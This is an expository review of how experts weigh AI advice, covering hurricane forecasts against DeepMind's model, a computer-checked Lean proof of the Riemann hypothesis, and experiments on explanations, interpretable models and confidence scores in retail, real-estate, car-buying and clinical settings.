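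Distrust therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low number of fixes, unless maintainers elsewhere had much worse experiences than curl's. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger since September and recorded 15 more fixes. Checking 12,000 findings at an hour each would take six people a full working year, and a maintainer who confirms a flaw still has to write, test and release a correction. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, which can waste a maintainer's time even when they are accurate.

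The count also leaves out part of the benefit, because the ledger doesn't cover flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as KIberblick notes. KIberblick also says Anthropic's figures don't support some of VulnCheck's criticism. A project could find out why reports went unanswered by paying someone to check a random sample of them. If most proved genuine, and the maintainers had expected that, they lacked time. If the maintainers had expected fewer to be genuine, they had trusted the reports too little.

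### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model

Weather forecasters can't test a forecast before acting on it, but they soon find out whether it was right. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) predicts a storm's path and strength over the next five days. Its forecasters compare many computer models, most of which solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. In 2025 they used AI models in live forecasting for the first time, including one that Google DeepMind developed with the center.

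DeepMind's model learned from records of past weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract. Forecasters could still measure the model's accuracy without understanding those patterns. Unlike a truck repair, a forecast doesn't change the outcome, so its accuracy record has no selective labels problem. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how the center tested the new tools before using them for operational decisions and brought them in as forecasters gained experience.

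*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), by NHC staff and a university colleague, gives the official results for 2025. It compares the forecasters' errors with the model's on the same storms. The table shows the average distance between a storm's predicted and actual position, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 kilometres).

| Days ahead | Atlantic: forecasters | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: forecasters | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
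|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In eight of the ten comparisons, the forecasters would have done better by copying the model. Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpasses every individual model was true of the older models over the three years to 2025, but the table shows that it does not hold for DeepMind's.

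The forecasters may still have used the model reasonably in 2025, because they had no earlier season to judge it by and forecasts from some of the AI models didn't always arrive in time. The season also provided less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The five-day Atlantic figures are based on 59 forecasts from a handful of storms.

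Copying the model would also have made some of their other forecasts worse. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters predicted wind strength better than DeepMind's model at every range. Three days ahead, their average error was 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for the model. In the Atlantic, the two were about equal. The forecasters also had to judge each AI model separately. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple method based on past averages, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

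Forecasters did sometimes let the model influence a difficult call. KION reports that it gave them unusual confidence that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly, about three days before the storm hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane in October 2025. Slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, show that the forecasters' average five-day track error for Melissa was about half the recent norm, and that DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better. Hogsett warns against judging a model by one storm.

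By 2026 the forecasters had a full season's record, but the model stayed ahead. Preliminary figures from Franklin, covering storms in both oceans up to 6 September, show DeepMind beating the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that it was still ahead in mid-October. Official figures for 2026 aren't out yet, and the Atlantic had a quiet year, with ten named storms and only one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

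That hurricane, Isaias, shows how hard it can be to judge how much independent evidence there is when forecasts conflict. The traditional American and European systems predicted a landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the timing to within a few hours. A forecaster who treated the two traditional systems as independent evidence against DeepMind's forecast would have given them too much weight, because they work in similar ways and made the same mistake. The AI models all predicted that the storm would go further east, but most such models learn from similar historical data, so their agreement should also count for less.

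### Giving up some accuracy for steadiness

The forecasters also want their forecasts to be consistent, because officials use them to order evacuations, and a forecast that jumps back and forth every six hours is hard to act on. Local 10 explains that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency.

Suppose the model moves a storm's predicted landfall 60 miles east, and the forecasters move theirs by half that, 30 miles. If the model returns to its old position six hours later, they have avoided half of a needless jump. If it stays at the new position and they close half of the remaining gap with each forecast, their total shift reaches 45 miles at the next forecast and 52.5 at the one after. Someone who looked only at the first forecast would calculate a weight on advice of 0.5 and might call it under-reliance. When the shift is real, this caution makes the forecast worse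 for the first 12 hours.

DeepMind's track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, were smaller than the official forecast's, but its predictions jumped around before settling on a shift to the east. The NHC moved its forecast east gradually. Franklin thought the official forecast had converged on the storm's track sooner and had been more consistent about its timing.

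Steadiness may explain all of the accuracy gap or only a small part of it. One could find out by averaging enough of DeepMind's most recent forecasts to make them as steady as the official ones, then comparing the errors. If the averaged forecasts were still more accurate, the forecasters would be giving the model too little weight even by their own standards.

### A proof of 17 million lines

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a result so thoroughly that the reliability of its source stops mattering. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines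 of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps that follow from axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks each step. Whether a step is valid doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the check works equally well for a famous mathematician, a stranger and an AI.

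People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right thing. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified the proof a day after its release, lists four conditions:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The proof used a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and that experts had vetted. Such details need care. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. That function has no value at the number 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point explicitly.
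2. The code has to compile without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. The proof has to be valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

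The checkers worked on an exported copy that couldn't run code, so a malicious program hidden in the original files could not have interfered. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which covered all 175,187 files and showed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein later confirmed a shortened version of 76,000 lines.

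With a check this strong, the expert's first opinion hardly matters. Maier points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, so a mathematician might have given a new claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the combined checks would accept a false proof one time in a billion and always accept a correct one, the mathematician should now put the odds that the proof is correct at about a million to one. A colleague who started at 50% would end at a billion to one, and neither would need to estimate how often Claude is right.

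Few of the other experts could use a check like this, because it requires an exactly stated claim and a fixed rule for testing it. A bug report with a test that crashes the program comes close, since the program crashes whether or not anyone trusts the sender, but someone still has to judge whether an attacker could exploit the bug. No program can confirm that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and forecasters can fully test a storm forecast only by waiting to see what happens.

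### What the check leaves out

Mathematicians can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis, so the many theorems that assume it hold outright. But they can't learn from the check of the proof why the hypothesis is true, which ideas in the proof are new, or where else those ideas might work.

Writing that explanation is slow even with help from AI. Within two days of the proof's release, Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary mathematics. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further claims. The guide doesn't fully prove any of the 13, and it relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. Readers can be certain the proof is correct because a computer has checked it, but they will have to wait for an explanation of the whole argument.

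Some uses don't require that understanding. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how researchers who formalised the prime number theorem, an older result, added pieces to Lean's library that others can use in later proofs. Someone writing a later proof can use such a piece without studying how it works, much as programmers use code they didn't write. But a mathematician deciding whether the new method could settle a different conjecture needs to know more than that the proof is correct. An AI system could offer an opinion on that, but until someone turned the opinion into a proof, the mathematician would have to decide how far to trust it.

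## Trials of explanations and of models that can be read

Few experts have a tool that can settle whether advice is right, as a proof checker can for a proof. For the rest, the usual proposal is that AI systems should give reasons for their advice. If experts reject good advice because they can't inspect it, seeing the reasons should make them accept more good advice. They should also catch more errors, since wrong advice often has bad reasons behind it. A trial can test both predictions only if it measures responses to right and wrong advice separately.

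To supply reasons for a model's output, developers can build a readable (or interpretable) model, which is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short weighted sum. Or they can keep an opaque model and add a method that explains its output afterwards, such as by highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most affected the result. Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, call these after-the-fact explanations "insincere-by-design" and favour readable models. The explanations that language models write have a similar weakness, because they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

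### The case for giving doctors reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, write that a hospital can measure a black box's accuracy by comparing its recommendations with existing data. They therefore reject the argument that doctors need to see how an AI works to know whether it is accurate. Their own argument is about what a doctor can do when she and the AI disagree.

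Suppose a doctor favours one treatment, and an AI with a better record than any doctor recommends another without saying why. If she sticks with her choice, she knowingly chooses the option more likely to be wrong. If she switches, she acts against her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it, and she can't fully explain the decision to her patient.

Experts who can see the reasons for an AI's advice can check them before deciding whether to follow it. In an example from Lim and colleagues, the doctor sees that the AI gave weight to the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked, which gives her a medical reason to change her mind. She will also know about the risk when she sees her next patient. If she had found that the AI was relying on a false association, she would have had an equally good reason to reject its advice.

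An AI's reasons can be useful even when it agrees with the expert. Lim and colleagues imagine a nurse who senses that a patient is going into cardiac arrest but can't say why. If the AI points to the patient's breathing pattern, the nurse learns a sign to look for. They argue that such exchanges could keep practitioners' skills from fading, and that skilled practitioners are better at judging when to rely on an AI.

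The theory of correct weights gives another argument for explaining AI advice, because a reason could show whether the AI's evidence is new or repeats what the doctor has already seen. An accuracy figure doesn't show this.

Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency has some value, which a hospital may have to weigh against the greater accuracy of an opaque model. They also discuss cases where a true account of the AI's reasoning is useless. In one, an AI recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. The patient can't tell whether playing badminton indicates something relevant or is just a coincidence in the data.

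A language model could instead write a plausible justification for every recommendation. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. If the defence is equally convincing whether the decision is right or wrong, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind about the decision.

It is also doubtful whether experts would use an AI's true reasons well. The Danish family doctors counted the dipstick result twice even when they knew the AI had already used it.

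### Stock allocators who overruled the formula they understood

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested the value of a readable model at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store, and a store runs out if they send too few.

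For half of the decisions, the allocators received a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, a method anyone could follow. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine learning model that was much harder to understand, which used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Recommendations from both models conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

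The allocators accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and made better decisions with it. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school, Brown reports that in situations where the two models performed about equally well, allocators who overruled the readable one ran out of stock more often, sold less and brought in less revenue.

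To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. Their first explanation is overconfident troubleshooting. Allocators overestimated how well they understood the process, so when the readable model produced a surprising number, they worked out how the model had calculated it, made up a story about what had gone wrong, and overruled it.

Suppose, for example, that the formula weights the last three weeks' sales at 50%, 30% and 20%, most recent first, and that a store sold 100, 40 and 40 bags in those weeks. The formula recommends 70. An allocator who knows that last week's jump came from a promotion, now over, can sensibly cut the order to 40. Another allocator knows of no promotion but decides that last week was a fluke and also cuts the order to 40. If demand has really grown, the store will run out. Both allocators can see that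 last week's sales raised the recommendation, but only the first knows why those sales were high.

The second explanation is that the allocators knew their colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. Unsure what would sell, they trusted the model because respected peers had worked on it.

The two models therefore differed in more than readability. An allocator who knew that a holiday was coming had good reason to correct the simple average, which ignored holidays, and less reason to correct the learned model. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the higher acceptance of the opaque model to the combination of peer involvement and allocators' inability to question it. The experiment can't show how much each contributed. A company could find out by giving everyone the same recommendations and varying only whether the formula was visible and whether colleagues had tested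 it.

These were professionals making real decisions, which is rare in research on explanations. But the result may not carry over to a radiologist, who can look at the spot the AI has marked. An allocator can't examine a handbag to find out how many customers will want it next week, so they can do little with a surprising recommendation except speculate about it. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that in such work even an optimal choice can look wrong in hindsight, which may make people hesitant to use AI. The truck technicians are in a similar position when an alert warns of a future breakdown.

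The finding about peers probably applies more widely. If a hospital asked some of its own radiologists to help choose a tool, their colleagues might well use it more. That would improve decisions only if those radiologists had tested the tool properly, because their endorsement would also increase acceptance of a poor one.

### The same prediction with the formula shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which about 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Every participant saw the same predictions for the same apartments, which avoided the difficulty of comparing two different models. Only some participants could see the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment.

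In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features, even though relying on them more would have made their estimates more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, so stated trust again failed to match reliance.

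The researchers also included an apartment that the model was bound to misprice. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. The model priced it at $1.5 million. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this figure than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the source of the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

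Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. Two later experiments fit that idea. In one, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. In the other, seeing the formula did harm again, except among participants who also saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a tiny flat without any message, so the harm may be smaller among experts. But an expert who spends time studying a model's workings has less time for the case.

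A more recent experiment compared readability with another remedy, letting people adjust the advice. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 online participants to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model advising them added up a separate contribution from each of six factors. Half saw six graphs of these contributions before they started, and the rest saw nothing about how the model worked. All participants learned that its average error was 80 bicycles.

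One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged for all 20 questions and working without the model. Another group faced the same choice, but those who chose the model could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. A third group saw every prediction and could change it as much as they liked.

| | Chose the model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 51.1% | 128 |
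| Changes of up to 50 allowed | 73.9% | 110 |
| Any change allowed | No choice needed | 100 |

Many more people chose to use the model when they could make small changes, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found in an earlier experiment. Seeing the graphs made little difference. In the two groups that had a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 1,300 participants.

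The adjustments don't seem to have helped. If the model's error on these questions was 80, people in the first group who refused it must have been off by about 179 on average. If those who refused it in the second group were equally inaccurate, people who used the model and adjusted its estimates were off by about 85. They did slightly worse than the model alone but far better than they would have done without it.

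Letting people adjust a model's advice therefore mainly helps those who would otherwise refuse to use the model at all. Doctors and weather forecasters can normally change any recommendation as much as they like. Participants with the same freedom were off by 100 on average, so they would still have done better to leave the model's predictions unchanged.

### More persuasive when right and when wrong

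Seeing inside a model didn't make people follow it significantly more closely for ordinary apartments, or choose it significantly more often for bicycle rentals. Written explanations and partial results are easier to understand than a formula, and they seem to increase acceptance. The study of used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues shows how this increase affects people's use of right and wrong advice.

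The 240 participants were private car buyers in Germany and Austria. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers had arranged for this advice to be right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, some also saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

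| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by five points from the first row to the last because people followed more of the advice. They accepted about ten points more of the right advice and eight points more of the wrong advice, which raised their scores because the AI was usually right. Someone who measured only accuracy might conclude that people had become better judges of the advice. With the same changes in behaviour, the fullest display would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time. People would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time.

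The separate verdicts significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected. Explanations had no clear effect of their own on that share, but the experiment was too small to rule one out.

When the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference to people's behaviour.

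Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed, so agreement gave no reason for extra confidence. Both verdicts also came from the same language model and could share its mistakes. The participants had made much the same error as an expert who counts one shadow twice. (Outside the experiment, disagreement between two verdicts may well be a sign of trouble. These participants got no feedback from which they could have learned that.)

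*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar result among people closer to the profession. The researchers gave each of 257 medical students in China 15 real clinical cases, along with advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. The students estimated the probabilities of different diagnoses before and after seeing the advice, and some received an explanation with it. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

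With an AI of that accuracy, the net gain is about 1.9 points. Khanna and colleagues give 3.2, which is the gain from correct advice before subtracting the losses from incorrect advice. The students behaved as if an AI that explained itself was right 88% of the time when its advice was correct, and 79% of the time when it was incorrect. Both figures are too high. The students also underestimated how much explanations would influence them.

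Students who had been unsure gained 13.8 points from right advice with an explanation and lost 14.4 from wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues stress how vulnerable this makes them. But right advice was nearly three times as common as wrong advice, so if the AI was right as often in the unsure students' cases as in the other cases, these students gained about six points on balance.

Longer explanations can also be more persuasive. In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people estimated the probability that a language model's answers to general-knowledge and exam questions were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, although the longer versions were no more accurate and didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

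Whether more persuasive explanations help an expert depends on who is usually right when the expert and the AI disagree. Suppose a specialist is right on 90 yes-or-no cases in 100 and an AI is right on 80. They disagree on 20 cases, and the specialist is right on 15 of these. If more persuasive explanations lead the specialist to give way in four of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, the specialist will on average lose three correct answers and gain one. If the AI were right on 15 of the 20 instead, the same explanations would on average gain three and lose one. A hospital that wanted only this effect could get it more easily by telling its doctors to defer more often.

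### Trials with clinicians

A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues discuss, gives little support to the idea that experts may be better than car buyers or students at spotting a bad explanation because they know more about its subject. The experiment asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases that included a chest X-ray. Some clinicians received predictions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, and some of these clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the AI.

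The biased predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps could have helped the clinicians notice that the AI was relying on the wrong things, but few seem to have noticed. Jabbour and colleagues suggest simpler displays, designed with clinicians, and Lim and colleagues would add training in how to read them.

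Philipp Spitzer, Stefan Feuerriegel and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a trial with radiologists. The radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with images, either without AI or with a language model's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw the comparison.

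The researchers think that the reasoning helped radiologists to find and correct the model's errors. This is plausible because a radiologist can check a statement about an image against the image. But the car buyers' accuracy also rose when they saw more, for a different reason. Evidence for the researchers' explanation would have to show that radiologists also rejected more of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning. The overall gain is good for patients if the model in use is as accurate as the one in the trial.

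The comparison format's poor performance is surprising, because a list of alternatives should discourage a radiologist from settling too early on one diagnosis. Perhaps the list also made the correct answer less prominent, or included several plausible wrong answers.

### Reasons that an expert can check

A reason is useful, and not merely persuasive, if the expert can test it against something other than the AI. Circles on a CT scan let the lung radiologists at the US teaching hospital do this, while the bone-age radiologists had only a number. A programmer can easily check a bug report that includes a test that crashes the program, and a doctor can easily check a diagnosis that mentions an abnormal potassium level by looking up the result.

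Checking an AI's answer also has to take less effort than redoing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes and a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, explanations that made the AI's answer easy to check reduced over-reliance. In easy mazes they made little difference, because people could check the answer without them. This suggests that doctors with three minutes per patient will benefit from an explanation only if they can check it in seconds.

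Most of the explanations in the trials fail this test. The formula for apartment prices showed how the model had reached $1.5 million, but a reader had to look at the apartment to judge whether that was too much. Agreement between two verdicts from the same language model doesn't verify either one. A fluent paragraph may contain claims that a reader could verify, or it may only restate the conclusion, and it may convince the reader in either case.

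An expert can check a reason that a model gives even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. If a language model writes that there is fluid at the base of the left lung, for example, the radiologist can look for the fluid. This is the best reply to Babic and Cohen's objection, at least for a single case.

An expert who wants to know where a system will go wrong needs explanations that show what actually produced its output. Suppose an AI tends to mistake surgical scars for tumours. If a heat map correctly shows that a scar produced the flag, the doctor can dismiss the flag and watch for scars in future. A heat map that wrongly highlights healthy tissue beside the scar teaches the doctor nothing about this weakness, and the doctor may order a biopsy. Lim and colleagues also note that a justification written afterwards doesn't show whether the same reasoning would work on new cases.

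Even an explanation that passes every check can mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a doctor thinks pneumonia and heart failure are equally likely. An AI recommends treating pneumonia and cites a finding that is three times as common in pneumonia. The doctor confirms the finding and raises the probability of pneumonia to 75%. But the patient's records also contain a finding that is four times as common in heart failure, which the explanation left out. With both findings, assuming they are independent, the probability of pneumonia is 43%, so the recommended treatment is more likely to be wrong than right.

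An explanation can guard against this by including the strongest evidence against its own recommendation. The radiologists' trial tested something similar, a comparison of several diagnoses, which did worse than step-by-step reasoning. A shorter version that gives one recommendation and the finding that fits it least might keep the benefit of the contrary evidence without making the answer hard to find. Researchers could test it by including some wrong recommendations and counting how many of them doctors reject, with and without that finding.

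## Trials of confidence displays, worded doubt and withheld advice

A confidence score is a single number, so it takes less time to use than an explanation, which an expert has to read and check. If a model reports 95% on cases it nearly always gets right and 55% on cases it often gets wrong, an expert can concentrate on the second group. Developers can also have a system state its doubt in words, or give no advice when its confidence is low. These remedies work only if the model's confidence is accurate for the case at hand and the expert responds to it sensibly.

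### Where a confidence score comes from

An image classifier calculates a number for each possible answer and converts these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. The percentages look like probabilities, but Gor and colleagues note that in modern neural networks they often don't match how often the model is right. Developers can correct the percentages using cases they kept out of training. For a yes-or-no question, one method divides the model's log-odds by a constant chosen to fit those cases. If the constant is 2, a score of 99% becomes 91%, and 60% becomes 55%.

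A developer can estimate a language model's confidence by asking it for a number, calculating the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or repeating the question and counting how often the same answer comes back. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, cite evidence that the stated number can be better calibrated than the one calculated from word probabilities. They add that models are often overconfident, and that the quality of the estimate varies with the model, the task and the way of asking.

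To check a score, researchers group cases by stated confidence and count how many answers in each group were right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 scans:

| Stated confidence | Scans | Right answers | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 70% | 200 | 142 | 71% |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 90% | 300 | 264 | 88% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the first and last columns, weighted by the number of scans. Here it is one percentage point, which is excellent.

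But suppose that 30 of the 300 scans in the last row were of children, and that the model had been trained almost entirely on scans of adults. It might have been right on 252 of the 270 adults (93%) and only 12 of the 30 children (40%), and the table would look the same. A doctor who relied on the 90% score for a child would be badly misled. Dividing every score by a constant wouldn't fix this. But the doctor can see that the patient is a child, and has good reason to discount the score if they know what the model was trained on. Even a good record over thousands of cases, like that of AlphaFold's scores, doesn't rule out this problem.

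Some systems show a list of possible answers instead of a percentage. A method called conformal prediction makes each list long enough that, for example, at least 90% of lists contain the right answer. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* explains that this guarantee assumes exchangeable data, which roughly means that new cases come from the same mixture as the old ones. The guarantee would therefore fail at a clinic that began to see many more children. The lists can also be hard to use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such lists with several experts' labels for the same cell images. The lists reliably included the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

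### Showing the score to professionals

In a randomised trial, pharmacists benefited from seeing how uncertain an AI model was. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had them do a mock version of a routine check for wrongly filled medication. Some pharmacists saw how confident the AI was, and others saw only its verdict. Those who saw only the verdict took longest to decide and did worse when the AI gave bad advice. Showing the uncertainty helped protect against advice to approve the wrong medicine. It could also prompt unnecessary double-checks, but these are far less serious than giving a patient the wrong drug.

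The results were less favourable in breast care. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without AI and then ten with each of four AI displays, three of which included probabilities. The AI was 81% accurate. High confidence scores raised the clinicians' trust but led them to over-rely on the AI, which made their diagnoses less accurate. When the scores were low, they agreed with the AI less and took longer.

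Taking longer over a doubtful recommendation is sensible, but the clinicians may also have slowed down because images that are hard for the AI are often hard for people. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice and tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

Showing people an AI's confidence score doesn't necessarily make them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants who saw the AI's confidence accepted wrong advice less often than those who didn't, but they also rejected right advice more often. By contrast, the car buyers who saw more of an AI's reasoning accepted more advice, both right and wrong. In each case, part of the effect was that people became more or less willing to defer to the AI in general.

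An uncertainty score does not flag errors that the model makes confidently. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small test in which five medical experts each judged nine classifications of blood cells. The model was right with low uncertainty on three, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on three. Even when the experts could see the uncertainty scores, they agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses to wrong classifications. An explanation of where the uncertainty came from then made them more confident in the right answers and less confident in the uncertain wrong ones, but the researchers report no such improvement for the confident errors.

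Experts may be able to judge when to doubt an AI's advice without a numerical confidence score, by watching whether its prediction stays stable. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners looking for abnormal tissue in the oesophagus. After seeing the AI's advice, they changed 91 wrong answers to right ones and 31 right answers to wrong ones. The AI's prediction had been stable in 82.2% of the good changes and 37.5% of the bad ones. By these figures, about 86% of the changes that followed a stable prediction were improvements, compared with fewer than half of the others. An examiner who notices that the prediction keeps changing therefore has a reason to keep their own answer.

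In the quiz study too, Gor and colleagues found that an AI teammate's confidence score did little to predict whether a team switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Players could check that evidence against what they knew, but they had no way to check a score.

Some studies measured how much clinicians trusted AI advice but not whether they trusted the right advice. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Showing the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds. The faster reviews could do harm if the physicians also spent less time on bad outlines.

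Doctors also ask for a track record. One of the primary care doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* wanted the tool judged by the same standards as any other test, including its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags). Another had heard in a briefing that the sensitivity was high, and felt reassured that scans reported as normal probably were normal. This inference is roughly right, and the Danish family doctors had failed to make it from their AI's error rates.

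It is less clear whether a track record changes decisions. The people who judged ages from photographs made almost no use of one. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely. Doctors' trust averaged 4.95 for a familiar clinical score and 4.65 for an AI shown with its performance figures. But more agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust, so the trust ratings were a poor guide to behaviour here too. Because the AI was always right, the experiment could not show whether performance figures help doctors reject errors.

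With both kinds of display, doctors must combine the AI's evidence with their own. A randomised study registered at UCSF is designed to test a display that does some of this combining, by showing clinicians a probability of disease already updated by Bayes' rule. It will also test whether adding a 95% interval to the AI's prediction improves diagnosis for patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

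### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A miscalibrated confidence score can cancel much of the benefit of AI advice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city was in a photograph, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only the scores differed.

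| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

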